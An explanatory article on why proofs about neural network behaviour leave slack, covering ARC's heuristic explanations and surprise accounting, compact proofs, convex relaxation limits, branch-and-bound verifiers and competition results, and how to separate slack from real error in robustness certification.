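But this pattern does not account for the slack, because it makes the true error larger than random numbers would. Random signs already explain why the error is so small compared with the bound. In the modular addition networks of the previous section, the error was well below what random phases would produce, which suggests an arrangement nobody has fully described. The error in the attention scores is slightly above what chance would produce, so no such arrangement needs to exist there.

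In a sense, people already know that the leftovers are unrelated to one another and only lack an efficient way to prove it, though one could still count this fact as missing from the explanation. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common, and that there is often no short explanation a person could follow for why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Sophistication, a concept from computer science, helps to separate explanation from compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random string has a very high Kolmogorov complexity because a program can print it only by listing its digits. Yet, as ARC points out in a 2026 overview of its research, the only important fact about such a string is that it is random. Sophistication measures only the part of the description that captures structure, which for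 a random string is almost nothing. The leftover matrices likewise contain very little structure to understand, even though a proof may have to account for thousands of their numbers.

### Assuming that there is no structure

ARC concludes from the work on largest-number networks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network could interact, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling these interactions out means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. ARC's 2024 examples of this difficulty include the beliefs that every digit is equally common in π and that the output of a good cryptographic hash function looks random.

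Gross offered Filan an analogy from biology. A proof that a person will grow would have to describe how growth works. It would also have to list all the poisons that could stop growth, some of them lethal in tiny doses, and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them.

ARC's alternative to proof is a heuristic explanation. The method is to assume by default that there is no structure, make the best guess on that basis, and revise the guess whenever someone points out structure. For example, the best guess for the share of zeros among the digits of π is 1/10. Unlike a valid proof, such a conclusion is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it.

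Interpretability researchers already reason this way. They may explain a neuron that detects curves in images by pointing to its connections from earlier curve detectors. ARC notes that this proves little by itself, because another neuron could cancel the signal. People reasonably assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

Another example comes from number theory, where ARC considers a function that equals +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. The signs have no known pattern, so the natural guess is that they behave like independent coin flips and average close to zero over a billion numbers. ARC noted that this independence was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. More precisely, the hypothesis implies that the running total of the signs grows about as slowly as a total of coin flips would. Mathematicians have proved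 the weaker claim that the two signs are equally common in the long run.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, drafted a heuristic explanation of one of the networks that pick the largest number. It follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are. Since both methods use nearly the same understanding of the network, much of the cubic proof's slack must come from requiring a guarantee.

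### Counting surprise

Proofs can be graded on length and tightness, but a heuristic explanation guarantees nothing, so it needs a different measure. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly predicting a fair coin flip counts as one bit. The first part is similar to the length of a proof and the second to its slack, but these two can be added into a single score because they share a unit.

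ARC's worked example is the circuit of 15 AND and OR gates described earlier, which outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Each of the 256 outputs then has a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, so the total is 107.25 bits.

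Comparing the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit shows that, in the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other has none. Corresponding inputs are therefore always opposites, with a correlation of −1. Each pair of corresponding gates then halves this correlation on average, because it is preserved if one gate is an AND and the other an OR, and drops to zero if both are the same. After three layers the correlation is −0.125, which raises the chance that the final gate outputs "true" to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. But the pattern covers 15 pairs of connections and so takes 15 bits to describe, which offsets nearly the whole gain.

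Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Noting this for seven pairs takes 7 more bits and shows that the two halves are exact opposites, which makes the output certain.

| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
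| All the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation amounts to a proof. The two partial ones give no guarantee, because an OR gate can output "false", but surprise accounting still credits them for what they explain. The example also shows a weakness of searching by this score. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the full explanation, yet finding it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so a search for immediate gains alone could easily stop there.

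Surprise accounting also helps to decide when there is nothing more to explain. ARC chose the gates in the top half at random and made the bottom half its negation, so there is no reason to expect a further pattern. For a trained network, ARC's working definition of full understanding is an estimate that leaves no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimisation used in training, according to 4o4-ai's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, a summary of ARC's work on very small networks. The largest network that ARC considers more or less completely understood by this standard has 32 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest number in a short list.

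### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025, ARC set itself the more concrete target of matching random sampling, the standard described earlier for estimates of averages. This requires a view on which facts deserve an explanation. ARC imagines a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 on about 49% of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50%. Roughly 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. It might come from gates that share inputs, which an explanation should point out. But perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. Chance alone would produce a difference this small in so few cases. The explanation should then identify the ten bits that matter and leave the estimator to run all 1,024 combinations, without giving a reason for the 49%.

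ARC has reached its target for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the method mentioned earlier, which tracks the mean, the variance and more complicated correlations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. To reach a typical error of ε in a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while this method takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

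The advantage is largest for rare events, which sampling tends to miss. Using about as much computation as drawing N samples, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

These results show that calculating with noise can be much more productive than bounding it. However, they come from networks that have no structure by design, and the error is averaged over random choices of the weights. AIcrowd, which is running a public contest with ARC to improve on these methods, says the methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC expects them to need changes for trained networks, where training may have made a few complicated correlations important. The estimator would need information about which correlations to track, and ARC does not yet know how to produce it.

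### Removing, arranging or sampling the noise

Gross accepts that random terms are probably the biggest problem for proofs about large networks, but he told Filan that he had not found any fundamental obstacle. He has a different response for each kind of noise.

Some noise has no function anywhere in the network. Researchers can suppress it by training the network a little further, which changes the network rather than the proof.

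Other noise comes from parts of the network that are useful elsewhere, so suppressing it would cause damage. For example, a network may store many features as directions in the same space, where each feature slightly disturbs the others. Gross suggests derandomisation, which means replacing an arrangement that works by chance with one that follows a rule. A proof could then use the rule instead of checking every pair of features.

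Gross would also accept a weaker guarantee for the noisy parts. Filan proposed computing a random sample of entries in the product of the leftover matrices and inferring that the rest are small. This assumes nothing about how the weights arose, because the randomness lies in the choice of entries to check. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out the details. One complication is that the same matrices contribute to several paths through the network, so errors estimated for different paths may not be independent.

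Sampling entries also works better for averages than for extremes. The product of the leftovers has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. If one of them is enormous, a random check of 64 entries has only about a 1.6% chance of including it. Missing it might not matter much for a bound on average accuracy, since one entry affects only the lists that contain a particular pair of numbers, but it could invalidate a worst-case bound.

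Gross described how a proof could cover the structured parts of a network while sampling or a heuristic estimate covers the rest. The slack in the proved part would then be a better measure of missing understanding, because noise would no longer inflate it. But someone would first have to decide which parts count as noise.

### Checking that vectors are nearly orthogonal

Gross's example of useful noise was a set of random vectors. In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. Proving that no pair in a particular set overlaps much is harder. The obvious method is to calculate every dot product, and 50,000 vectors form about 1.25 billion pairs.

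Calculating the average overlap takes much less computation. If V is the matrix whose rows are the n vectors, each of length d, the sum of all the squared dot products equals the squared Frobenius norm of VᵀV. That matrix has only d × d entries, so the calculation takes about nd² steps instead of n²d. With 50,000 vectors and 1,000 dimensions, that is about one-fiftieth as many steps. But the average can be small even if two of the vectors point in exactly the same direction, and a worst-case proof has to rule that out.

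In 2025, Gross told Filan that finding any method faster than comparing every pair to check that vectors are nearly orthogonal would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless one chose the vectors systematically. He did not name the problems, but a well-known candidate is the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a set of n vectors of zeros and ones contains an orthogonal pair. Researchers have conjectured that once the vectors are somewhat longer than log n, no algorithm can solve it in time n^c for any fixed c below 2.

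The main support for that conjecture was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns how long it takes to decide whether a list of logical conditions has a solution. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which SETH implies, so SETH is false too. According to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic*, the model found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, in which each condition involves three variables, in roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n variables.

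Refuting SETH does not make near-orthogonality easy to check. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even though SETH is false. The refutation removes a reason to believe that the problem is hard, but it doesn't provide a fast algorithm. Gross's problem also differs from the standard one because his vectors contain arbitrary numbers and only need to be nearly orthogonal. And a proof can include hints that took a long time to find, so the relevant time is how long it takes to check near-orthogonality with the best possible hint.

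If someone found a fast check, it would remove slack from proofs about many networks at once without teaching us anything new about how any of them work. That slack would have come from a shortfall in proof search, caused by a gap in computer science rather than in interpretability.

### What a default guess can miss

The main objection to heuristic explanations is that structure may exist even when none is known. For example, suppose that in the earlier calculation each inner dimension of the four matrices had a random sign, and each matrix entry were the product of the signs of the inner dimensions it connects. Every sign would then appear twice in each of the 32,768 terms and cancel, so all the terms would be positive and the sum would be 32,768 instead of about 181.

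Someone who looked at the entries of each matrix separately would notice nothing, because about half are still positive and half negative. The default guess would remain 181. The bound from the Frobenius norms would not change either, since it depends only on the sizes of the entries, but it would still be correct, because it allowed for this arrangement from the start. That allowance is what makes it so loose for the ordinary network. (The singular values would reveal the pattern, because matrices with signs of this kind have one very strong piece.)

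The largest-number network is a mild real example. An estimate that treats the leftovers as random puts the largest difference within a row at 1.31, but the actual value is 1.85. The best bound in the table is 5.67. The estimate is much closer than the bound, but it can't serve as a limit because it is too low.

ARC concedes that an estimator based on default assumptions "could have terrible performance", but believes that every such failure has a structural reason, which someone could supply as advice to correct the estimate. ARC calls this conjecture the no-coincidence principle. Even if it is true, it provides no method for finding the reason and no rule for how long to search before concluding that there is none. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will make its conclusions robust, but it has no accepted measure of thoroughness.

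Some structure may be practically impossible to find in the trained network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn anything from its code except what the program does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, an estimator that had only the weights would treat the mechanism as noise. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. It does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

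The estimator may also have to rely on advice it cannot check, because ARC allows an explanation to include the claim that a network's weights are unusual in some way. ARC thinks this is acceptable if the advice comes from a process that tracked the training, because accuracy then depends on the process as a whole. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator could verify, but one natural version would multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which ARC does not expect to be feasible. A compact proof avoids this problem because a false explanation can only loosen its bound.

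## Slack from the method of proof

If a proof uses inequalities that are too crude, its bound can be loose even for a two-neuron network with no noise. Verification researchers treat this as normal and look for the steps in the verifier's calculation that loosen the bound the most.

### Intervals, triangles and lines

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, the range calculation from the first section. If each input xᵢ to a neuron lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the neuron's sum z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b is at most

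b + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over negative weights).

Swapping the lᵢ and uᵢ gives the lower limit. If z lies between l and u, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). This takes little more computation than running the network, but it keeps only a separate range for each neuron and ignores that the neurons all depend on the same inputs.

The triangle relaxation keeps the link between each neuron's sum z and its output y. If the neuron is unstable, so that l is negative and u is positive, the relaxation replaces y = ReLU(z) with three inequalities, the last of which is the upper line used earlier for the absolute-value network:

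y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains both straight pieces of the ReLU. (A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) A stable neuron needs no relaxation because it is already a straight line. A linear programming solver then finds the largest output that satisfies the inequalities for all the neurons at once. Finding the best ranges l and u requires solving a separate problem for every neuron, which is slow for a large network.

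Linear bound propagation avoids the solver by keeping only one line above and one line below each unstable neuron:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN, an algorithm published in 2018, uses these lines to work backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
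2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Write the sums z in terms of the neurons in the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. The result is a linear function a·x + d that is never below the output. If each input can move by at most ε from x₀, the largest value of this function is a·x₀ + d + ε Σ|aᵢ|.

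The computation grows with the square of the number of layers, because every layer needs its own backward pass to find the ranges l and u. The verifier α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes α to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, work through a small network that shows what the lines gain and what they still lose. One of its neurons receives

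ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1.

Each ReLU can output up to 2, so intervals give an upper bound of 4. The upper lines for the two ReLUs are (a + b)/2 + 1 and (a − b)/2 + 1. Their sum is a + 2, which is at most 3, while the true maximum is 2. Each line touches its own ReLU, but the two never touch at the same input, and their sum stays at least 1 above the function everywhere. Lowering the sum by 1 therefore keeps it valid and gives the exact maximum. Zelazny and colleagues built a verifier that uses an optimisation program to estimate such gaps and subtract them, which removes slack without anyone learning what the network does.

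### Two identical neurons

Now consider a network that subtracts a neuron from an exact copy of itself:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The output is always 0, and nothing about the network remains to be explained. Interval bounds still allow an output of 1, because each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1.

The triangle relaxation does better. Call the two outputs y₁ and y₂. The first is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second is at least max(0, x), so

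y₁ − y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/2. With a single lower line of slope α instead of two lower lines, the bound becomes 1/2 + |1/2 − α|. This is again 1/2 if α is 1/2, but it is 1 if α is 0 or 1, which is no better than with intervals.

To remove the remaining 1/2 of slack, a proof must use the fact that y₁ = y₂. A neuron-by-neuron method cannot express this fact, because each of its inequalities involves only one neuron's output. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows each output to be anything from 0 to 1/2, and no inequality forces them to be equal. The same relaxation left no slack in the absolute-value network only because the terms in x happened to cancel.

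How much slack there is also depends on how someone writes the network down. If we merge the two neurons, the network becomes 0 × ReLU(x), and even intervals give the exact answer. ReluSplitter, a tool that supplied test problems for the 2026 verification competition, goes in the opposite direction. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by making stable neurons unstable. A simple rewriting with this effect would take a neuron that always passes on its sum z and use

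ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c

instead. This equals z for any constant c, but both of its neurons are unstable if z can fall on either side of c. Ladner and colleagues list 120 original and rewritten problems of this type, with three times the usual time limit for the rewritten ones. The network computes the same function before and after, so the extra difficulty comes only from its form.

### The convex relaxation barrier

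Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness in neuron-by-neuron relaxations:

- The verifier works out a separate range for each neuron in a layer, which amounts to enclosing the layer's possible values in a box. The box includes combinations that no input produces.
- Looseness accumulates over layers, because a range that is too wide in one layer widens the ranges in the next. The triangle's upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). This is 1/2 for a range from −1 to 1, but 1 if earlier looseness has stretched the range to run from −2 to 2.
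- Every unstable neuron adds a triangle, and with it some slack.

Salman and colleagues also proved that a large family of verifiers can at best match the triangle relaxation with the tightest possible ranges. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to intervals, CROWN and several methods that look quite different because they solve the mathematical dual of the problem.

In the experiment described earlier, which took more than 22 processor-years, the gap between attacks and the best relaxation was 1.5- to 5-fold for classifiers of handwritten digits trained normally or against attacks, and 1.5- to 2-fold for classifiers of small colour photographs.

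Such a gap could come from weak attacks as well as loose proofs. Salman and colleagues also ran an exact solver, which treats both pieces of each ReLU separately, for up to an hour per image. The table gives the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong, either unchanged or after some allowed change. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the size of the change is given as a fraction of the full brightness range.

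| Training | Largest change per pixel | Errors found | Exact solver's bound | Best triangle bound | Faster linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |

In the last row, the exact solver proves that the true error is at most 34.37%. This means at least 27 points of the triangle bound are slack, regardless of how strong the attacks were. The solver ran out of time on some images, so its bound may be loose too.

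Salman and colleagues got similar results for untrained networks with random weights, which had no learned mechanism for anyone to overlook.

### Relating neurons to one another

One way past the barrier is to use inequalities that involve more than one neuron. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1:

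max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both numbers are 1, although the true maximum is 1. The relaxation leaves out the constraint that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, which holds because x₁ is at most 1. Adding x₂ to this tighter bound gives exactly 1.

The extra inequality relates the neuron's output to one of the numbers in its sum, whereas the triangle uses only the sum as a whole. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) use a relaxation that includes every inequality of this type and treats a weighted sum and the ReLU that follows it as a single unit. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the neuron, but a program can quickly find the one that the current solution violates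 most, so De Palma and colleagues add inequalities as they need them. They got better bounds than a general-purpose solver in about a tenth of the time.

This relaxation would not help with the two identical neurons, because each of their sums has only one input. Removing their slack requires an inequality that contains both outputs. A multi-neuron relaxation can provide one by finding the smallest convex region that contains every possible combination of a group's inputs and outputs. For the identical neurons, every such combination satisfies y₁ = y₂, so the whole region does too, and the slack disappears.

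### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem also removes the slack. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where its sum is at most 0 and one where it is at least 0, so the neuron is stable in each. One split is enough for the identical neurons, since both output 0 on one side and x on the other.

Once a verifier has split every unstable neuron, the relaxation is exact, so branch and bound is complete. But with n unstable neurons, it may have to solve 2ⁿ subproblems. Verifiers drop a subproblem as soon as the relaxation proves the property there, so tighter relaxations can reduce the number of subproblems even when splitting alone would eventually succeed. Mao and colleagues show that the best multi-neuron relaxation never needs more subproblems than a neuron-by-neuron one in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer.

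The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won the field's annual competition in both 2025 and 2026. The 2025 version added a step that discards parts of a subproblem already known to be safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' report that this step more than halved the running time when they verified the stability of certain control systems.

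α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 main track, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers' results also include SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. This comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and entered only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. Even so, whenever SuperSimple failed to prove a property that α,β-CROWN proved, the cause was its method, not the network.

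Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, with 1,947 proofs. Its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months.

Neither tool has solved the problem. On the hardest of six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN left 14.33% of the test images undecided after 1,000 seconds per image.

### Geometric and functional loss

In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that linear bound propagation loses precision, which they call geometric and functional loss. Geometric loss occurs when the verifier replaces the set of values that a layer's sums can take with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss occurs when the linear bounds it uses over that set are looser than they need to be.

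The slack of 1/2 for the identical neurons is geometric loss. Their sums z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so the possible pairs lie on the diagonal of a square, but the verifier's linear bound must hold over the whole square. The difference between the neurons is 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (−1, 0), both on the edge of the square. A linear bound that holds at both points must be at least 1/2 at their midpoint, (0, 0), which is on the diagonal. If the bound had to hold only on the diagonal, it could be the constant 0.

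Chiu and colleagues study perturbations that are limited by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the allowed inputs form a ball. The corners of the smallest box that encloses an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 32 times as far for a layer of 1,024 neurons. The verifier α-CROWN uses such boxes, and its slack comes entirely from their shape, because its bounding lines are as tight as the boxes permit.

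SDP-CROWN, the 2025 method discussed earlier, adds an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual neurons. But a layer's weights usually tilt the true set, and an untilted ellipsoid around a thin, tilted set can be far too wide. The method also has functional loss, because it takes the slopes of its lines from α-CROWN and can only shift the lines, so it often cannot fully use the smaller set.

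The new method keeps the tilted shape and also optimises the slopes. The table gives its certified accuracy on four image classifiers and the upper limit that attacks set on that accuracy. β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, had up to 150 seconds per image.

| Images and training | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branch and bound | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
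| Digits, normal | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| Digits, against attacks | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| Photographs, normal | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| Photographs, against attacks | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

For the second classifier, the gap between proof and attack falls from 98.5 points to 2. This required no study of how the classifier works, so nearly the entire gap had come from the method of proof. Splitting helped far less than a better relaxation. β-CROWN, which uses splitting, took an average of 147 seconds per image to reach 2.5%, while the new method reached 90.5% in about four seconds without splitting.

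Chiu and colleagues also added the improvements one at a time. On networks whose outputs can change quickly, optimising the slopes tightened the bounds, and keeping the tilted shape tightened them further. The advantage grew with perturbation size. For the photographs, a gap of about 14 points remains in both cases. This gap may be slack that a better method would remove, or harmful perturbations that the attacks missed.

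### What relaxations cannot reach

Improving proofs within a given class cannot remove all the slack. For intervals, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that any network that classifies just three points has some true property, concerning those points, that intervals cannot establish. The paper's result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. Suppose the points are a distance of 2 apart, so a classifier could tolerate any perturbation smaller than 1. For every radius r below 1, there is a set of roughly 1/r such points for which no one-hidden-layer network, however it is trained, can be proved robust at that radius with intervals.

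Mao and colleagues proved that even the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation fails on a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1. This relaxation treats all the neurons in a layer jointly and uses the smallest convex region that contains their possible values, so no practical verifier that relaxes one layer at a time can be tighter.

The first layer of this network turns the inputs into a pair of numbers (u₁, u₂). The possible pairs fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

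|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

Over the pairs that can occur, the smallest value is 1. But any convex region that contains the tips of both spikes also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the value is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0, and the slack is at least 1. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the slack to at least 1,000. Mao and colleagues show that the relative error can also be arbitrarily large, so the result is not only an effect of scale.

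Treating several layers together avoids the problem only if the relaxation covers every layer in the network. If it covers any fixed fraction less than the whole, inserting enough layers that pass their inputs on unchanged will still separate the two halves of the network. Mao and colleagues have had all their proofs checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

These results concern a single relaxation of the whole problem, so they do not apply to branch and bound. Rewriting the network can also help. Every ReLU network has an equivalent that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly, though the known construction requires the exact bounds in advance. This does not hold for neuron-by-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues recount that Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger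 of two numbers.

### From a loose proof to missing knowledge

These limits yield a short argument about what slack can show:

1. Every neuron-by-neuron proof about the two identical neurons, without splitting, leaves a slack of at least 1/2.
2. We understand that network completely.
3. Slack in proofs of this class can therefore occur without any gap in understanding, so finding it in another network does not by itself show that there is a gap.

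The first premise is a calculation, and the result about the larger of two numbers extends it to every network that computes a familiar function. The second premise holds beyond toy examples, because people can build much larger networks whose workings they know in full. One of the competition's benchmarks turns logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, so the builder knows what each neuron is for. Half of the hidden part computes the formula, and the other half checks that each input is exactly 0 or 1.

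The conclusion holds only for a class of proofs. Gross and colleagues link slack to missing understanding, but their argument allows any valid proof of a given length. A very short proof can show that the output is 0 by checking that the two neurons have identical weights. The unavoidable slack is therefore zero, and the 1/2 is a shortfall in proof search. The example doesn't refute their argument, but anyone who applies the argument to a real network can measure only the slack of the proofs that people have tried.

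The networks built from formulas raise a problem even when any proof is allowed. Proving that such a network never produces a certain output amounts to proving that its formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that, for some formulas without solutions, no proof system has a short proof of this. If so, even the best proof of moderate length would leave slack for the corresponding networks. Their builders know exactly how the networks work but not this consequence of the mechanism, just as someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

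### Is choosing a split a kind of knowledge?

A defender of the link between slack and understanding can reply that the tighter proofs contain extra knowledge. Closing the gap for the identical neurons requires choosing to relate those two neurons or to split the inputs at 0, and a good choice depends on the network. On this view, slack still measures missing knowledge, including knowledge of which neurons to relate or where to split the inputs.

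Verifiers, however, make these choices without human help. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) limited computation by calculating joint inequalities for only a small subset of neurons. They chose the subset using existing branching heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding which neuron to split next. They added this method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits. The new version solved 49% more problems than Marabou alone and took 17% less time.

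The heuristics select neurons whose individual relaxations are too loose. They use the network's weights but require no information about what a neuron responds to or what function it serves. The procedure would run the same way on a network with random weights.

The finished proof does contain facts about the network. For instance, it may establish that one neuron is off whenever another is on. A reader could learn from these facts, especially if they are few and hold for all inputs. The mean+diff trick in the largest-number networks is an example, because it relies on the single fact that the direct path hardly depends on the last number.

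We can learn much less from most verification problems. A typical problem concerns small changes to a single image, and the splits that solve it may not help with the next image. A difficult problem can require thousands of splits, and a proof of that size is more like a list of checked cases than an explanation. If choosing the splits counts as knowledge, then a program has that knowledge after running unattended for a minute. Slack might still measure what a proof leaves out, but it would no longer indicate what people fail to understand.

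## Telling slack apart from real error

When a verifier can neither prove nor disprove a property, the property may be true and the proof too loose to show it, or the property may be false and nobody has found a counterexample. Some people mistakenly count every unproved case as a failure of the network, and others mistakenly attribute real failures to loose proofs.

### Counting unproved cases as failures

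Certified accuracy is only a lower limit on a classifier's robustness. For one of Chiu and colleagues' digit classifiers, it ranged from 0% to 96.5% depending on the verifier. Anyone who took the 0% as the classifier's actual robustness would have wrongly concluded that an attacker could fool it on every image.

The same mistake distorts comparisons between networks, because some are easier to verify than others. Salman and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on attacked images and the other trained to have a low certified error. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, a fast linear bound showed that the first classifier's error was at most 71.34% and the second's at most 18.32%, a gap of 53 points. An exact solver then showed that the first's error was between 16.25% and 34.37% and the second's was 14.45%. The real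 gap is therefore between 1.8 and 19.9 points, and at least 33 of the 53 points arose because the linear bound was looser for the first classifier.

### Blaming the verifier for real failures

A gap can also be wide because the attack is weak. Standard attacks follow the slope of the network's output, so they fail when the slope is uninformative, even if many harmful inputs exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change that crosses a rounding threshold could still change the network's answer.

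*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed, without proof, that the defences withstood attackers who knew everything about the network. Seven of the nine relied on useless slopes of this kind. The paper presents attacks designed to get around this problem. For example, against a defence that randomly changes the input, the attack averages the slope over many random draws.

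The study also listed warning signs, such as a one-step attack that works better than one with many steps. Other researchers began to use five of these signs as a test for defences. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the test and still seem robust only because the attacks on it were weak.

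The counterexamples hidden in *SoundnessBench* are real errors that look like slack. *SoundnessBench* trained its networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. It kept a planted counterexample only if several strong attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In the two networks where the distance was measured, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs. The permitted regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction, so an attack had a very small target.

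In four of the networks, one version of α,β-CROWN settled none of the 36 planted cases within 100 seconds. It also failed to prove 22 of the 40 ordinary cases, where no attack had found a counterexample. A user who saw only the verifier's results could not have told the planted cases from those 22.

### Narrowing the bracket

The true error lies between the largest error found by attack and the certified bound. If a stronger attack finds a larger error, part of the gap was real error, and if a better proof lowers the bound, part of it was slack. Whatever gap remains could still be either.

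When we compare the brackets for two networks, we know which error is larger only if the lower end of one bracket is above the upper end of the other. Suppose the error of one network lies between 1 and 10 and that of another between 2 and 20. Both ends are higher for the second network, but the true errors could be 9 for the first and 3 for the second.

Both ends of the gap must also be valid. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about image transformers, and no other entrant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Ladner and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition because most benchmarks have no way to check such claims on hard problems.

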